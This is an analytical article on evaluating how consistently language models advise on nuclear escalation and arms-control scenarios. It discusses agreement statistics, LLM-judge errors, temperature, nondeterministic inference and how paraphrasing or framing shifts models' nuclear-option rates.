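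Shuffling the order of the options can affect the consistency results. In an extreme case, a model that always picks the second of two options would give the same recommendation every time if the order were fixed. If the order were shuffled, its five answers to a prompt would all have the same meaning for only one prompt in sixteen on average, because $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 1/16$. To separate the effect of position from that of the random word draws, an evaluator would have to repeat some prompts with the order fixed.

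In a second check, Jensen and colleagues tested whether the list of options left out answers that models would otherwise give. They reran one prompt from each of 17 scenarios with "None of the above" added, and asked any model that chose it to describe its alternative. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses and 28 of 72 responses in the other areas. Two of the researchers independently matched each alternative to the nearest listed option, without knowing which model had written it. At least one of them matched 28 of the 40 alternatives to the option that the same model had chosen most often in the main test, but both did so for only 20. The list therefore seems adequate for escalation but poor for arms control, where 14 of 24 responses rejected both options and all 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met.

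The design has other limits. Every prompt is in English and asks for a single choice, with no chance to request more information or consult an ally. The models have only a short system prompt, whereas a deployed tool would add documents, software and standing instructions that might change its behaviour. The escalation list has one option for restraint and four for threats or force. Recommending a hotline call in one run and a UN meeting in the next therefore counts as agreement, because both are "no escalation", while moving from threatening conventional force to using it counts as disagreement. Restrained advice may look more consistent partly for this reason.

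The published examples contain at least one labelling error. In a non-proliferation example, the option labelled "no intervention" is a military operation, while the option labelled "high intervention" is to take no action. If the same swap is in the data, it would distort the rates for that scenario, but not the unanimity rate, because five matching answers still match when their labels are swapped.

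The lack of human answers is harder to fix. If a model's five runs agree on half the prompts, nobody knows whether a human adviser answering the same questions on five different days would be more consistent. Jensen and colleagues therefore decline to specify an acceptable level of consistency.

### How many times to ask

Take again the model that answers the depot question with a conventional threat in seven runs out of ten and a nuclear threat in the rest. The chance that five independent runs all agree is

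$$0.7^5 + 0.3^5 \approx 0.17,$$

so about one test in six would wrongly suggest that the advice is perfectly repeatable. With 20 runs the chance falls below one in a thousand.

Detecting rare answers takes even more runs. If the model recommends using nuclear weapons in one answer out of twenty, there is a 77 per cent chance that the recommendation won't appear in five runs. An evaluator would need 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Five runs per prompt are enough to compare models across thousands of prompts, as Jensen and colleagues did, but too few to certify the answer to any particular prompt.

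The number of runs also affects the unanimity rate, the share of prompts on which every run gives the same answer. Each additional run is another chance for a different answer, so a unanimity rate from five runs isn't comparable with one from twenty. The average share of agreeing pairs doesn't depend on the number of runs. For the model above, it is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$.

### Unanimity rate and Krippendorff's alpha

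Jensen and colleagues report the unanimity rate alongside Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that researchers often use to check whether several people classify the same material in the same way. Here each run takes the place of a person. The formula is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, the share of pairs of answers from the same prompt that differ. $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, the share of pairs of answers drawn from the whole test that differ. Alpha is 1 when the runs agree perfectly and about 0 when answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers picked at random.

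For escalation, Jensen and colleagues count two answers as different only if they fall in different tiers (no escalation, conventional or nuclear). This invented test has four prompts and five runs of each:

| Prompt | Answers | Unanimous? | Pairs in different tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No escalation, five times | Yes | 0 of 10 |
| 2 | Conventional threat four times, conventional force once | No | 0 of 10 |
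| 3 | Nuclear threat, five times | Yes | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | Conventional threat four times, nuclear threat once | No | 4 of 10 |

The unanimity rate is two out of four, or 50 per cent. For alpha, 4 of the 40 pairs within prompts differ in tier, so $D_o = 0.10$. Of the 20 answers, 5 are no escalation, 9 are conventional and 6 are nuclear. These answers form 190 pairs, of which $5 \times 9 + 5 \times 6 + 9 \times 6 = 129$ differ, so $D_e = 129/190 \approx 0.68$. Alpha is therefore $1 - 0.10/0.68 \approx 0.85$.

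This model would look erratic from its 50 per cent unanimity alone, and dependable from its alpha of 0.85 alone. The measures differ mainly because a single departure breaks unanimity, while alpha depends on how many pairs disagree. Alpha also doesn't count the change in prompt 2, because both answers are conventional. If it counted every change of option, it would fall to 0.72. Neither figure shows that prompt 4 crosses the nuclear threshold, so Jensen and colleagues also report the share of prompts whose runs mix nuclear and non-nuclear options. That share is one in four here, and it is probably the figure an official would most want to know.

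### When nearly every answer is the same

Alpha becomes misleading when a model almost always gives the same answer. Suppose an evaluator asks 20 questions about whether a state should build nuclear weapons, five times each, and 99 of the 100 answers are no. Only one question gets mixed answers, so the unanimity rate is 95 per cent. Among answers to the same question, 4 of 200 pairs differ, so $D_o = 0.02$. Among all 100 answers, 99 of 4,950 pairs differ, so $D_e = 0.02$. Alpha is therefore exactly zero, the value for chance-level agreement.

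If the evaluator removes the one stray answer, both quantities become zero and the formula is undefined, though analysts conventionally treat this as perfect agreement. If a second stray answer appears on the same prompt, alpha rises to about 0.24, even though the model has become less consistent. If the second stray answer appears on a different prompt, alpha falls slightly below zero.

In the benchmark's proliferation scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected nuclear weapons every time and has an alpha of 1.00, but DeepSeek-V3.2, which rejected them in 99.93 per cent of its answers, has an alpha of 0.00. Jensen and colleagues rightly warn that alpha is unstable in these scenarios.

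Medical researchers have the same problem when nearly every case gets the same rating. In *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, ratings of the language and clarity of hospital documents had an alpha of 0.02. Gwet's AC2, a statistic designed to handle such lopsided ratings better, gave 0.88 for the same data. A simpler version, AC1, gives 0.98 for the hundred answers above. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* cautions that the usual verbal scale for kappa, a relative of alpha, does not apply to AC1. Plain percentage agreement is easier to understand, and *Automatic Bone Removal in CBCT Scans of the Body Trunk* reported it when almost all its ratings fell into one category.

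None of these statistics can compensate for questions that are too easy. If the model's answer to each scenario never changes, the evaluator learns that the model is stable on easy questions, but not how it behaves when the choice is close.

### What counts as one observation

A test with thousands of answers can contain much less evidence than it seems to. In the benchmark, each model gave 9,860 answers to the escalation prompts without framing, but these came from only 76 scenarios, and answers to the same scenario tend to resemble each other. If 10 per cent of the answers recommended a nuclear option, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence would be somewhere between about 0.6 and nearly 7 percentage points. The lower figure applies if all 9,860 answers are independent. The higher one applies if all answers within a scenario are identical, which reduces the effective sample to 76.

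Jensen and colleagues therefore treat the scenario as the unit of analysis for nuclear-option rates. They calculate the rate within each scenario and then average the rates with equal weight, so that a scenario with many country combinations does not dominate. To estimate uncertainty, they draw 10,000 new sets of scenarios at random from the original ones and recalculate the average for each set.

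Their unanimity rates, however, are shares of prompts, so scenarios with more prompts count for more. The rates also leave out any prompt without five valid answers. This makes little difference for most models, but GLM-4.7 failed to give a usable answer 196 times in the escalation scenarios and refused four times. An official who received a recommendation on one run and an error on the next would reasonably call that inconsistent too.

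The same caution applies to the 190 pairs behind each inconsistency score, because every answer belongs to 19 of them and one odd answer affects all 19. Shrivastava and colleagues deal with this by reporting the average from each group of 20 answers as a single data point. More groups would make the result for the Taiwan crisis more precise, but they would not show how a model behaves in a different crisis.

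### When another model scores the answers

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of paragraphs, so evaluators often have a second model classify them. To find a nuclear-option rate from free text, for example, they might ask this judge whether each answer recommends a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The judge's mistakes then enter the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the effect with two quantities: sensitivity $q_1$, the chance that the judge recognises a nuclear recommendation, and specificity $q_0$, the chance that it correctly clears a non-nuclear one. If the true rate is $\theta$, the expected reported rate is

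$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

With a true rate of 10 per cent, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the judge would report 13.5 per cent. The excess arises because non-nuclear answers are so common that even a small share of false alarms outweighs the nuclear ones it misses. If the evaluator knows both error rates, the formula can be reversed:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.135 - 0.05}{0.85} = 0.10.$$

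People have to label a sample of answers to estimate those error rates. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a fairly weak judge, it may take about 200 labelled answers to make the uncertainty interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

Collecting more answers does not remove this bias, as *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out. The bias is worse when the judge's accuracy differs between the two conditions being compared. Suppose a framing sentence about a nuclear strike makes a model discuss nuclear weapons at greater length but never changes its advice. If the judge's specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90 on these longer answers, the reported rate rises from 13.5 to 18 per cent, and the evaluator will wrongly conclude that the framing changed the model's advice. The human labels therefore have to cover both conditions.

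A judge's errors can also make runs appear to disagree. If all five answers to a prompt are non-nuclear and the judge labels each as non-nuclear with an independent probability of 0.95, it will label all five that way only 77 per cent of the time. Consistently non-nuclear advice would then appear inconsistent on about 23 per cent of prompts.

A language model acting as judge may rule differently when it reads the same action again. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured this with 378 player actions from nine scripted wargames. The judge set the difficulty of each action, and a die roll decided whether it succeeded. Epstein kept the actions and rolls fixed, so any change in outcome came from the judge. When the judge started from a difficulty set by a rulebook and could only adjust the ruling, running it again changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes. When it set the difficulty freely,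 14 to 16 per cent changed. Replacing one company's model with another's added about 3 percentage points to that, though nine games are too few to confirm the gap.

Overall totals can hide these changes. A panel of four models overturned 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only 8 because most of the changes cancelled out. Similarly, a judge could report a steady nuclear-option rate while classifying different answers as nuclear each time. Epstein recommends publishing the share of rulings that change when the same judge repeats its work, along with the judge's exact version, settings and rules, and the number of rulings behind each conclusion.

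Epstein had no human rulings for comparison, so the experiment shows how much the judges vary but not which of them is right. It also covers only one exercise, and its results may not carry over from setting odds in a game to scoring a written recommendation. Epstein also founded a consultancy that could profit from wider use of wargaming methods. Even so, the result suggests giving a judge definite categories and rules for borderline cases instead of asking for an overall impression.

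Using several judges does not fully solve the problem, because they may make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that calculations predicted a jury's accuracy poorly when they treated its members' errors as independent, but came within two percentage points when they allowed for shared errors. Disagreement within Epstein's panel was also no guide to which rulings were fragile, since outcomes changed about as often when its members were close together as when they were far apart. The four models could also answer that they were not sure, but none of them did in 1,511 rulings.

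## Asking the same question again

The simplest test of a model's advice is to send it the same prompt several times. The recommendation often changes, mostly because the model chooses its words partly at random, but the computers that run it can produce a different answer even without that randomness.

### What temperature does

Before the software picks a word, the model gives every candidate a score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and temperature is one of its terms. If candidate $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

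$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose a model answering the depot question has reached the point where it must name an option, and only three have a realistic chance.

| Option | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten conventional force | 2 | 66.5% | 99.3% |
| Threaten nuclear force | 1 | 24.5% | 0.7% |
| No escalation | 0 | 9.0% | Below 0.01% |

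At temperature 1, an official who asks once has about a one in four chance of getting a nuclear threat as the answer. At 0.2 the chance is about one in 150, because dividing the scores by 0.2 makes the gaps between them five times as wide. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring word each time, which is called greedy decoding.

A low temperature does much less to make answers consistent when the scores are close. If the nuclear threat scored 1.9 instead of 1, the model would still choose it 38 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.2. Officials are also most likely to want advice when the choice is close.

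Temperature applies to every word of the answer, so small chances of picking a different word add up. If the most likely word has a 99 per cent chance at each step, the model will pick it every time in a 100-word answer only 37 per cent of the time. Many of the changes only replace a word with a synonym, but some lead to a different recommendation.

### Free-text advice in 2024

Shrivastava and colleagues ran their Taiwan Strait crisis on five older models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They used a temperature of 1.0, then the default for all five, and collected 20 answers in each simulation. Every model's inconsistency score was above 0.25, the level they took to indicate some difference in meaning. GPT-4 varied most, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini varied least.

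For example, two of GPT-4's answers differ by 0.73 on this scale. One advises the president to open talks through the United Nations, withdraw the damaged destroyer for repairs, and send no more troops for now. The other also starts at the United Nations but doesn't mention withdrawing the ship. It proposes spending $200 million on automated defences for the task force and letting crews use flares and sound cannons when militia vessels threaten them. A president who received only the second answer might not think of withdrawing the ship that the militia was harassing.

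The researchers then continued the crisis with the model's first answer held fixed. They added that an American ship had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and asked what to do next. All five models became more consistent, whether China called for calm or sought more control over Taiwan. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a specific incident leaves fewer reasonable responses than a general crisis does. Another possible reason is that every run now had the same first answer in its prompt, and so the same policy to continue.

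To see how much of the variation came from temperature, the researchers repeated the opening crisis with the four OpenAI models at five other settings between 0.2 and 1.2. They left out Claude because Anthropic used a different temperature range. Answers were more consistent at lower temperatures, but even at 0.2 all four models varied more than synonyms or reordered sentences would explain, so the content of the memos was still changing. The score does not measure changes in the decision itself, so it is less clear how often those occurred.

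### Five runs of each nuclear prompt

Fixed options make it clear when the decision has changed. Across the eight models that Jensen and colleagues tested, all five runs agreed on 43 per cent of the escalation prompts.

| Model | All five runs agree | Runs mix nuclear and non-nuclear options | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% | 0.78 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% | 0.66 |
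| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% | 0.62 |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% | 0.46 |
| All models | 43% | 24% | Not reported |

Some disagreements are minor. On 53 per cent of prompts, all the answers stayed within one tier. This includes about 10 per cent of prompts where the runs differed only within the tier, for instance between threatening conventional force and using it. On roughly another 23 per cent, some runs recommended restraint and others conventional action. On the remaining 24 per cent, some runs recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use and others did not. This last group includes the widest splits, on 11 per cent of all prompts, where one run recommended no escalation and another recommended a nuclear option.

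Agreement was higher in the other subjects, at 65 per cent of prompts for arms control, 63 per cent for non-proliferation and 99 per cent for proliferation. Part of the difference comes from the number of options. A model that picked at random would be unanimous on one prompt in 16 with the two arms control options, but on only one in 625 with the five escalation options. Because chance agreement is so much more likely with two options, a 65 per cent unanimity rate on a choice between cooperating and not cooperating is not impressive.

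Gemini, the most consistent model, wasn't the most restrained. It recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its escalation answers. GLM and DeepSeek had the highest nuclear-option rates and the lowest consistency. For 78 per cent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers, at least one other run of the same prompt gave a non-nuclear answer. An official who received a nuclear recommendation from DeepSeek could therefore, in nearly four cases out of five, have received a non-nuclear one by asking a few more times.

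These figures reflect both the reshuffled options and the random draws. Order probably explains only a small part of the disagreement on escalation, where the models showed little overall preference for any position. But it could still have decided close choices on some prompts without affecting the averages much. The 43 per cent would probably be somewhat higher with a fixed order, but these data don't show by how much. An official might not care about the distinction, since whoever types the options has to pick an order and none is more correct than another.

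### What 43 per cent means for a single answer

A unanimity rate of 43 per cent doesn't mean that an official gets the model's usual answer only 43 per cent of the time. Suppose every prompt had one favoured answer, and each run gave that answer with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. All five runs would then give it with probability $p^5$, and

$$p^5 = 0.43 \quad\text{gives}\quad p \approx 0.845.$$

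On this assumption, a single run would give the favoured answer 84.5 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 94 per cent for Gemini and 76 per cent for DeepSeek.

The assumption is wrong, though, and the benchmark's own results show it. If $p$ were 0.845 on every prompt, at least four of the five runs would agree on

$$0.845^5 + 5 \times 0.845^4 \times 0.155 \approx 83\%$$

of prompts. Jensen and colleagues found 67 per cent. Differences between the models explain little of this gap, because giving each model its own value of $p$ only lowers the prediction to about 81 per cent. Most of it must come from differences between prompts. Some have an obvious answer for a given model, and others are close calls.

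A simple mixture fits much better. Suppose a third of the prompts always get the same answer, while on the rest the favoured answer appears 70 per cent of the time and the other answers are scattered over several options. All five runs would agree on about 45 per cent of prompts, and at least four would agree on about 69 per cent. Other mixtures would fit too, but 20 runs per prompt would rule out the uniform version. If $p$ were 0.845 for every prompt, only 3 per cent of prompts would get the same answer in all 20 runs, compared with about a third in the mixture.

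The 84.5 per cent average understates the problem for an official. On the easy prompts the model always gives its usual answer, but on the others it gives a different one three times in ten. An official who sees only one answer cannot tell which kind of prompt they have used.

Jensen and colleagues measured $p$ more directly in a smaller check, rerunning a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added. In 96 answers the model still chose one of the original options, and 77 per cent of these matched its most common earlier answer. The comparison is only rough, because the sample covered all four subjects and the extra option may have affected some choices.

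### Why temperature zero is not enough

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but the companies that run the models have not promised this. Google Cloud's *Experiment with parameter values* warned developers that answers at temperature zero were "mostly deterministic" but could vary slightly. Anthropic gave a similar warning in 2024, which led Shrivastava and colleagues to exclude Claude from their temperature-zero tests.

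The cause is rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and then 100 + 0.8 would round to 101.

Real processors keep many more digits, but a model's scores come from an enormous number of additions, and the scores' last digits can change in the same way. Usually this has no visible effect. But if "warning" and "dispersing" have almost the same score, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. *Deterministic, But Not Reliable* explains that such differences can grow over a long answer until the text visibly changes.

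Other customers' requests can change the order of the additions. A commercial service processes many people's requests together in a batch to use the hardware more efficiently. The small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, called kernels, divide up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. If an official sends the same depot question at a quiet hour and again at a busy one, the rounding may therefore differ.

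In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, argued that the main cause of this variation is the load on the server, which varies unpredictably and changes the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many engineers had instead blamed the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel processors finish their work. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users don't control which batch their request joins.

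The Thinking Machines team sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). After they replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which do the sums for each request in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines wants large language models to give consistent answers every time* reproduces another of the team's examples, in which DeepSeek 3.1 answers the same question differently at temperature zero.

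Two outputs count as different here if even one word differs, so 80 outputs could contain far fewer than 80 distinct pieces of advice. The experiment shows that batching changes the text. How often it would change a recommendation in a nuclear crisis depends on how often two words are nearly equally likely at a point where they lead to different options.

### What identical answers cost

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they don't use some of the optimizations that make large batches efficient. With the first version from Thinking Machines Lab, the model took about 61.5 per cent longer to run.

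Later that month, developers built the kernels into SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35 per cent with the two faster of its three attention kernels. The developers also ran several tests 50 times each with a small model, changing what else was in the batch. Every test produced a single output in deterministic mode, whereas in ordinary mode one test produced 18 different outputs and nearly all the others produced at least two.

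*LLM-42* (2026) found that when a service handles several customers' requests in one batch, a single request for a deterministic answer forces the whole batch to use slower kernels. In its test, this cut the number of words generated per second by 56 per cent for everyone in the batch. The paper proposes generating the answer with the fast kernels, checking it with a calculation whose order is fixed, and going back to the last confirmed word if the two disagree. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the overhead then depends on how many customers want determinism.

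Another method keeps the fast kernels but pads the batches so that the kernels always work on the same shapes. *CoRun* (2026) tested this on three large models, which generated 15 to 324 per cent more text per second than they did with batch-invariant kernels. The gain was greatest when many requests arrived at once and all needed deterministic answers, as they might on a server reserved for a defence ministry.

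*Vosti* (2026) points out that fixing the kernels alone is not enough. The surrounding software may split a long prompt into pieces, reuse work saved from an earlier request, or guess several words ahead and check them together. Any of these can change what the kernels receive, so a developer who wants identical answers has to control the whole system.

All of this makes the scores repeatable. If the temperature is above zero, the random draws have to be repeatable too, and this requires a seed. SGLang's method adds a random number $g_i$ to each score and picks the word with the highest value of

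$$\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i.$$

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which gives each word exactly its softmax probability of being picked. The software calculates them from the seed, so the same prompt and seed always lead to the same pick. In the depot example at temperature 1, a seed might produce the numbers 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3. The totals would then be 2.1 for the conventional threat, 2.5 for the nuclear threat and −0.3 for no escalation, and the model would recommend the nuclear threat every time it ran with that seed.

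Some commercial services accept a seed but do not guarantee deterministic output. Google Cloud, for example, describes its seed feature as a best effort.

Anyone who controls the servers can therefore make a model's output deterministic. LMSYS recommended its deterministic mode mainly for debugging, and few companies would make all their customers wait a third longer. But a government that asked a model a few hundred questions during a crisis would barely notice the delay.

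### Who can still set the temperature

Users of the leading commercial models have mostly lost control of the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the setting out of their requests, and some values produce an error. Anthropic had already removed the temperature setting with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also always reason before they answer and adjust the amount of reasoning themselves, so an evaluator can't shorten the process by turning reasoning off.

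Google deprecated the temperature setting on 21 July 2026. Two models released that day, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore any temperature a user sets, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google had already advised against changing the default temperature on its Gemini 3 models, saying it had optimised their reasoning for that value.

OpenAI restricted the temperature setting in its GPT-5 series. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's forum, a developer posted an error message after GPT-5 mini rejected a temperature of 0.2 and accepted only 1. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in a code change on GitHub, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept other values only when the user turns reasoning off. The Chinese company DeepSeek still lets users choose the temperature. DeepSeek's *The Temperature Parameter* gives a default of 1.0 and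 recommends 0.0 for coding and mathematics.

An evaluator can therefore no longer repeat the 2024 temperature tests on many current commercial models. It is particularly awkward when the service ignores the setting. Schmalbach points out in an article about the two Gemini models that the request still looks valid even though the setting no longer has any effect. An evaluator who asked for a temperature of zero would get no error and might publish results for a setting that the model never used.

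An armed force can avoid these restrictions by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. It can then choose the temperature, fix the seed and install deterministic kernels, but it cannot use models that companies offer only through their own services.

### A frozen draw is not a stable judgment

Suppose a ministry does all this and fixes the seed before anyone tests the model. The model then answers the depot question the same way every time. Given the scores in the table at the start of this section, about a quarter of all possible seeds lead the model to recommend a nuclear threat at temperature 1. If the ministry chose one of those seeds, the model would recommend a nuclear threat in every test and in the crisis itself. Its advice would look repeatable, even though most seeds would have produced a different recommendation.

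Temperature zero needs no seed, but it also fixes a single path through the possible answers, and that path need not lead to the model's most common recommendation. Imagine that an answer to the depot question can open in three ways:

| First word | Probability at temperature 1 | Recommendation that follows |
|---|---|---|
| "Disperse" | 40% | Threaten conventional force |
| "Signal" | 30% | Threaten nuclear force |
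| "Warn" | 30% | Threaten nuclear force |

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) always starts with "Disperse", so it always recommends the conventional threat. At temperature 1, the model would recommend the nuclear threat 60 per cent of the time, and a majority vote over many such runs would choose it. Neither recommendation is right just because a procedure favours it, but a test at temperature 0 would never show that the model can also recommend the nuclear threat.

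A frozen draw still lets an investigator recreate an answer exactly, and an evaluator who changes one word of a prompt can be sure that any difference in the output comes from that word. But to find out whether the model has a stable judgment on the depot question, the evaluator has to vary the seed and see whether the recommendation stays the same.

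## Rewording and reframing the question

An evaluator who fixes the random draws can change a prompt's wording and see the effect. The mildest change is a paraphrase. Other changes add pressure, a deadline or a new goal, which makes it harder to decide whether a different answer is a fault.

### Twenty versions of one prompt

Shrivastava and colleagues tested the effect of paraphrasing the prompt for their Taiwan Strait crisis scenario. They wrote two paraphrases of every bullet point, then built 20 new prompts by randomly choosing one of the three versions of each point. They collected one answer to each prompt from each of the four OpenAI models at temperature zero.

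The models' answers to reworded prompts differed by more than synonyms or reordered sentences would explain, but much less than their answers to a single unchanged prompt repeated 20 times at a temperature of 1.0. For three of the models, rewording caused about as much variation as a temperature of 0.2, and for GPT-4 it caused less. GPT-4o mini's answers varied least and GPT-3.5 Turbo's varied most.

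In a second test, the researchers changed the substance of the prompt. They combined five international crises, two roles for the model and two countries to advise, which again gave 20 prompts. Before comparing the answers, they masked the country names. The answers now varied roughly as much as those generated at temperatures between 0.6 and 0.8, or at 1.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Shrivastava and colleagues assumed that all 20 prompts called for the same decision, but they concede that what a model knows about each setting might affect its advice.

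The abstract of their paper makes a stronger claim, that inconsistency from "semantically equivalent prompt variations" can exceed inconsistency from temperature for most of the models. The detailed results support this only for the second set of prompts, which were not equivalent in meaning, and for most models only in comparison with the lower temperatures. For true paraphrases, the body of the paper reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that temperatures of 0.2 and above, including the default of 1.0, caused more variation in these models than rewording did.

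### What one answer per wording can hide

Temperature zero is a crude setting for this test. Suppose the depot question leads a model to recommend a nuclear threat 49 per cent of the time when the missiles "have struck" the base and 51 per cent of the time when they "have hit" it, and a conventional threat the rest of the time. If the model names its option at the start of its answer, greedy decoding switches the recommendation from the conventional threat to the nuclear one, even though the rate has barely changed. If the rate instead rises from 5 to 40 per cent, greedy decoding produces the conventional threat both times, and the evaluator misses a much larger shift.

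Rounding can also change an answer at temperature zero when the prompt stays the same. Some of the variation that Shrivastava and colleagues attribute to rewording may therefore have come from rounding on the servers.

A better test runs each wording many times and compares the rates. Overall agreement statistics are not enough, as a short calculation shows. Let $p$ be the chance of a nuclear recommendation under a wording picked at random, and $\bar p$ its average over all the wordings. The chance that one of two runs is nuclear and the other is not is

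$$\text{same wording: } E[2p(1-p)], \qquad \text{separately picked wordings: } 2\bar p(1-\bar p),$$

and the difference between the two is $2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$. If half the wordings give a nuclear rate of 20 per cent and the other half 40 per cent, the two figures are 0.40 and 0.42. The wording doubles the rate of nuclear advice, yet it hardly affects how often two runs disagree.

An evaluator needs about 80 runs of each wording to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large between two wordings. Twenty wordings would then take 1,600 answers per model and scenario, which is feasible for a few important scenarios.

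### Are newer models less sensitive to paraphrase?

There is little evidence on whether newer models are less sensitive to rewording on military questions. The 2024 paraphrase test covered four models from one company. The newest, GPT-4o mini, dates from July 2024 and varied least, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the oldest generation, varied most. This fits the idea that sensitivity is falling, but four models from one company cannot establish a trend. GPT-4o mini was also among the steadiest when the prompt did not change, so it may just write more uniform memos.

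Jensen and colleagues did not paraphrase the scenarios in their 2026 benchmark, so it doesn't show whether rewording changes current models' judgments. Their repeated runs do show that these models still face many close calls, where changing a verb is most likely to change the answer. This is a reason to run the paraphrase test on newer models, though it doesn't predict the result.

Research outside the military field is mixed. Shrivastava and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found inconsistent answers to prompts with the same meaning, and a 2024 study that found models fairly consistent across paraphrases. The 2024 study did find exceptions, particularly on controversial topics, which presumably include nuclear use.

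### One or two sentences of pressure

Jensen and colleagues did test framing. Both framed versions of their escalation prompts add a sentence about a threat to the state's survival, followed by one about either a strategic or a tactical nuclear strike. The table shows the change in the nuclear-option rate, in percentage points, after each addition, with statistically significant changes in bold.

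| Model | Rate without framing | Change with the strategic-strike version | Change with the tactical-strike version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.8% | **+8.3** | **+5.4** |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.8% | **+4.2** | +2.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 20.9% | **+4.1** | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.4% | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.9% | +1.7 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.6% | +1.1 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 13.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
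| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.3% | −0.5 | −1.3 |

The strategic-strike version raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations by half, or about one extra for every 12 questions, compared with one extra for every 24 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7.

For the other five models the researchers found no significant rise, but that doesn't prove there was none. They used a stricter threshold than the usual 5 per cent because, with 24 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance even if framing had no effect. Before that correction, the 95 per cent intervals for Qwen, ERNIE and Claude all lie above zero, though Claude's only barely (0.01 to 2.31 points), so small effects are plausible for these three. Gemini's interval runs from about −1.5 to +1.4, so a large average effect is unlikely. Even if the average effect is zero, the framing could have pushed the advice up on some prompts and down on others.

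It is unclear which sentence is responsible for the effect, because Jensen and colleagues never used the survival sentence alone. They also conclude that models show little evidence of distinguishing strategic from tactical nuclear use, since only DeepSeek and ERNIE answered the two versions significantly differently. But the strategic version produced the higher rate for seven of the eight models. The typical wordings also differ in more than the type of weapon. In the strategic version, some decision makers "are advocating" a strike, while in the tactical version a strike is only "a possible option". DeepSeek and ERNIE may have responded to the mention of advocates rather than to the type of weapon.

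Every version already listed nuclear use as an option, so the strike sentences added, at most, the information that someone favoured it or had raised it. An adviser might reasonably mention such pressure to a head of government, but it is harder to see why the pressure should change the adviser's own recommendation.

### Gains and losses

Psychologists have long known that people take more risks when they think they are losing. This is a central claim of prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested whether language models do the same. The models had three options in each scenario. In the military ones these were:

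| Option | Chance of success | Territorial points if it succeeds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Match | 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Escalate | 25% | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The options in each scenario yield the same number of points on average. Payne wrote one version of each scenario that stressed an opportunity to gain and another that stressed a threat of loss. GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two settings of Claude Sonnet 4 answered each version 25 times.

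In a border dispute, the models chose to match the opponent's move in 75 per cent of their answers to the loss version and 32 per cent of their answers to the gain version. In a maritime crisis, the figures were 75 and 45 per cent. In a dispute over a trade route, they mostly negotiated in both versions and matched the opponent's move slightly more often in the gain version. In the first two crises, the loss version moved the models from negotiation towards a proportionate response, but not towards the most dangerous option, gambling on escalation. They chose that option only once in more than 700 answers to the English-language crises.

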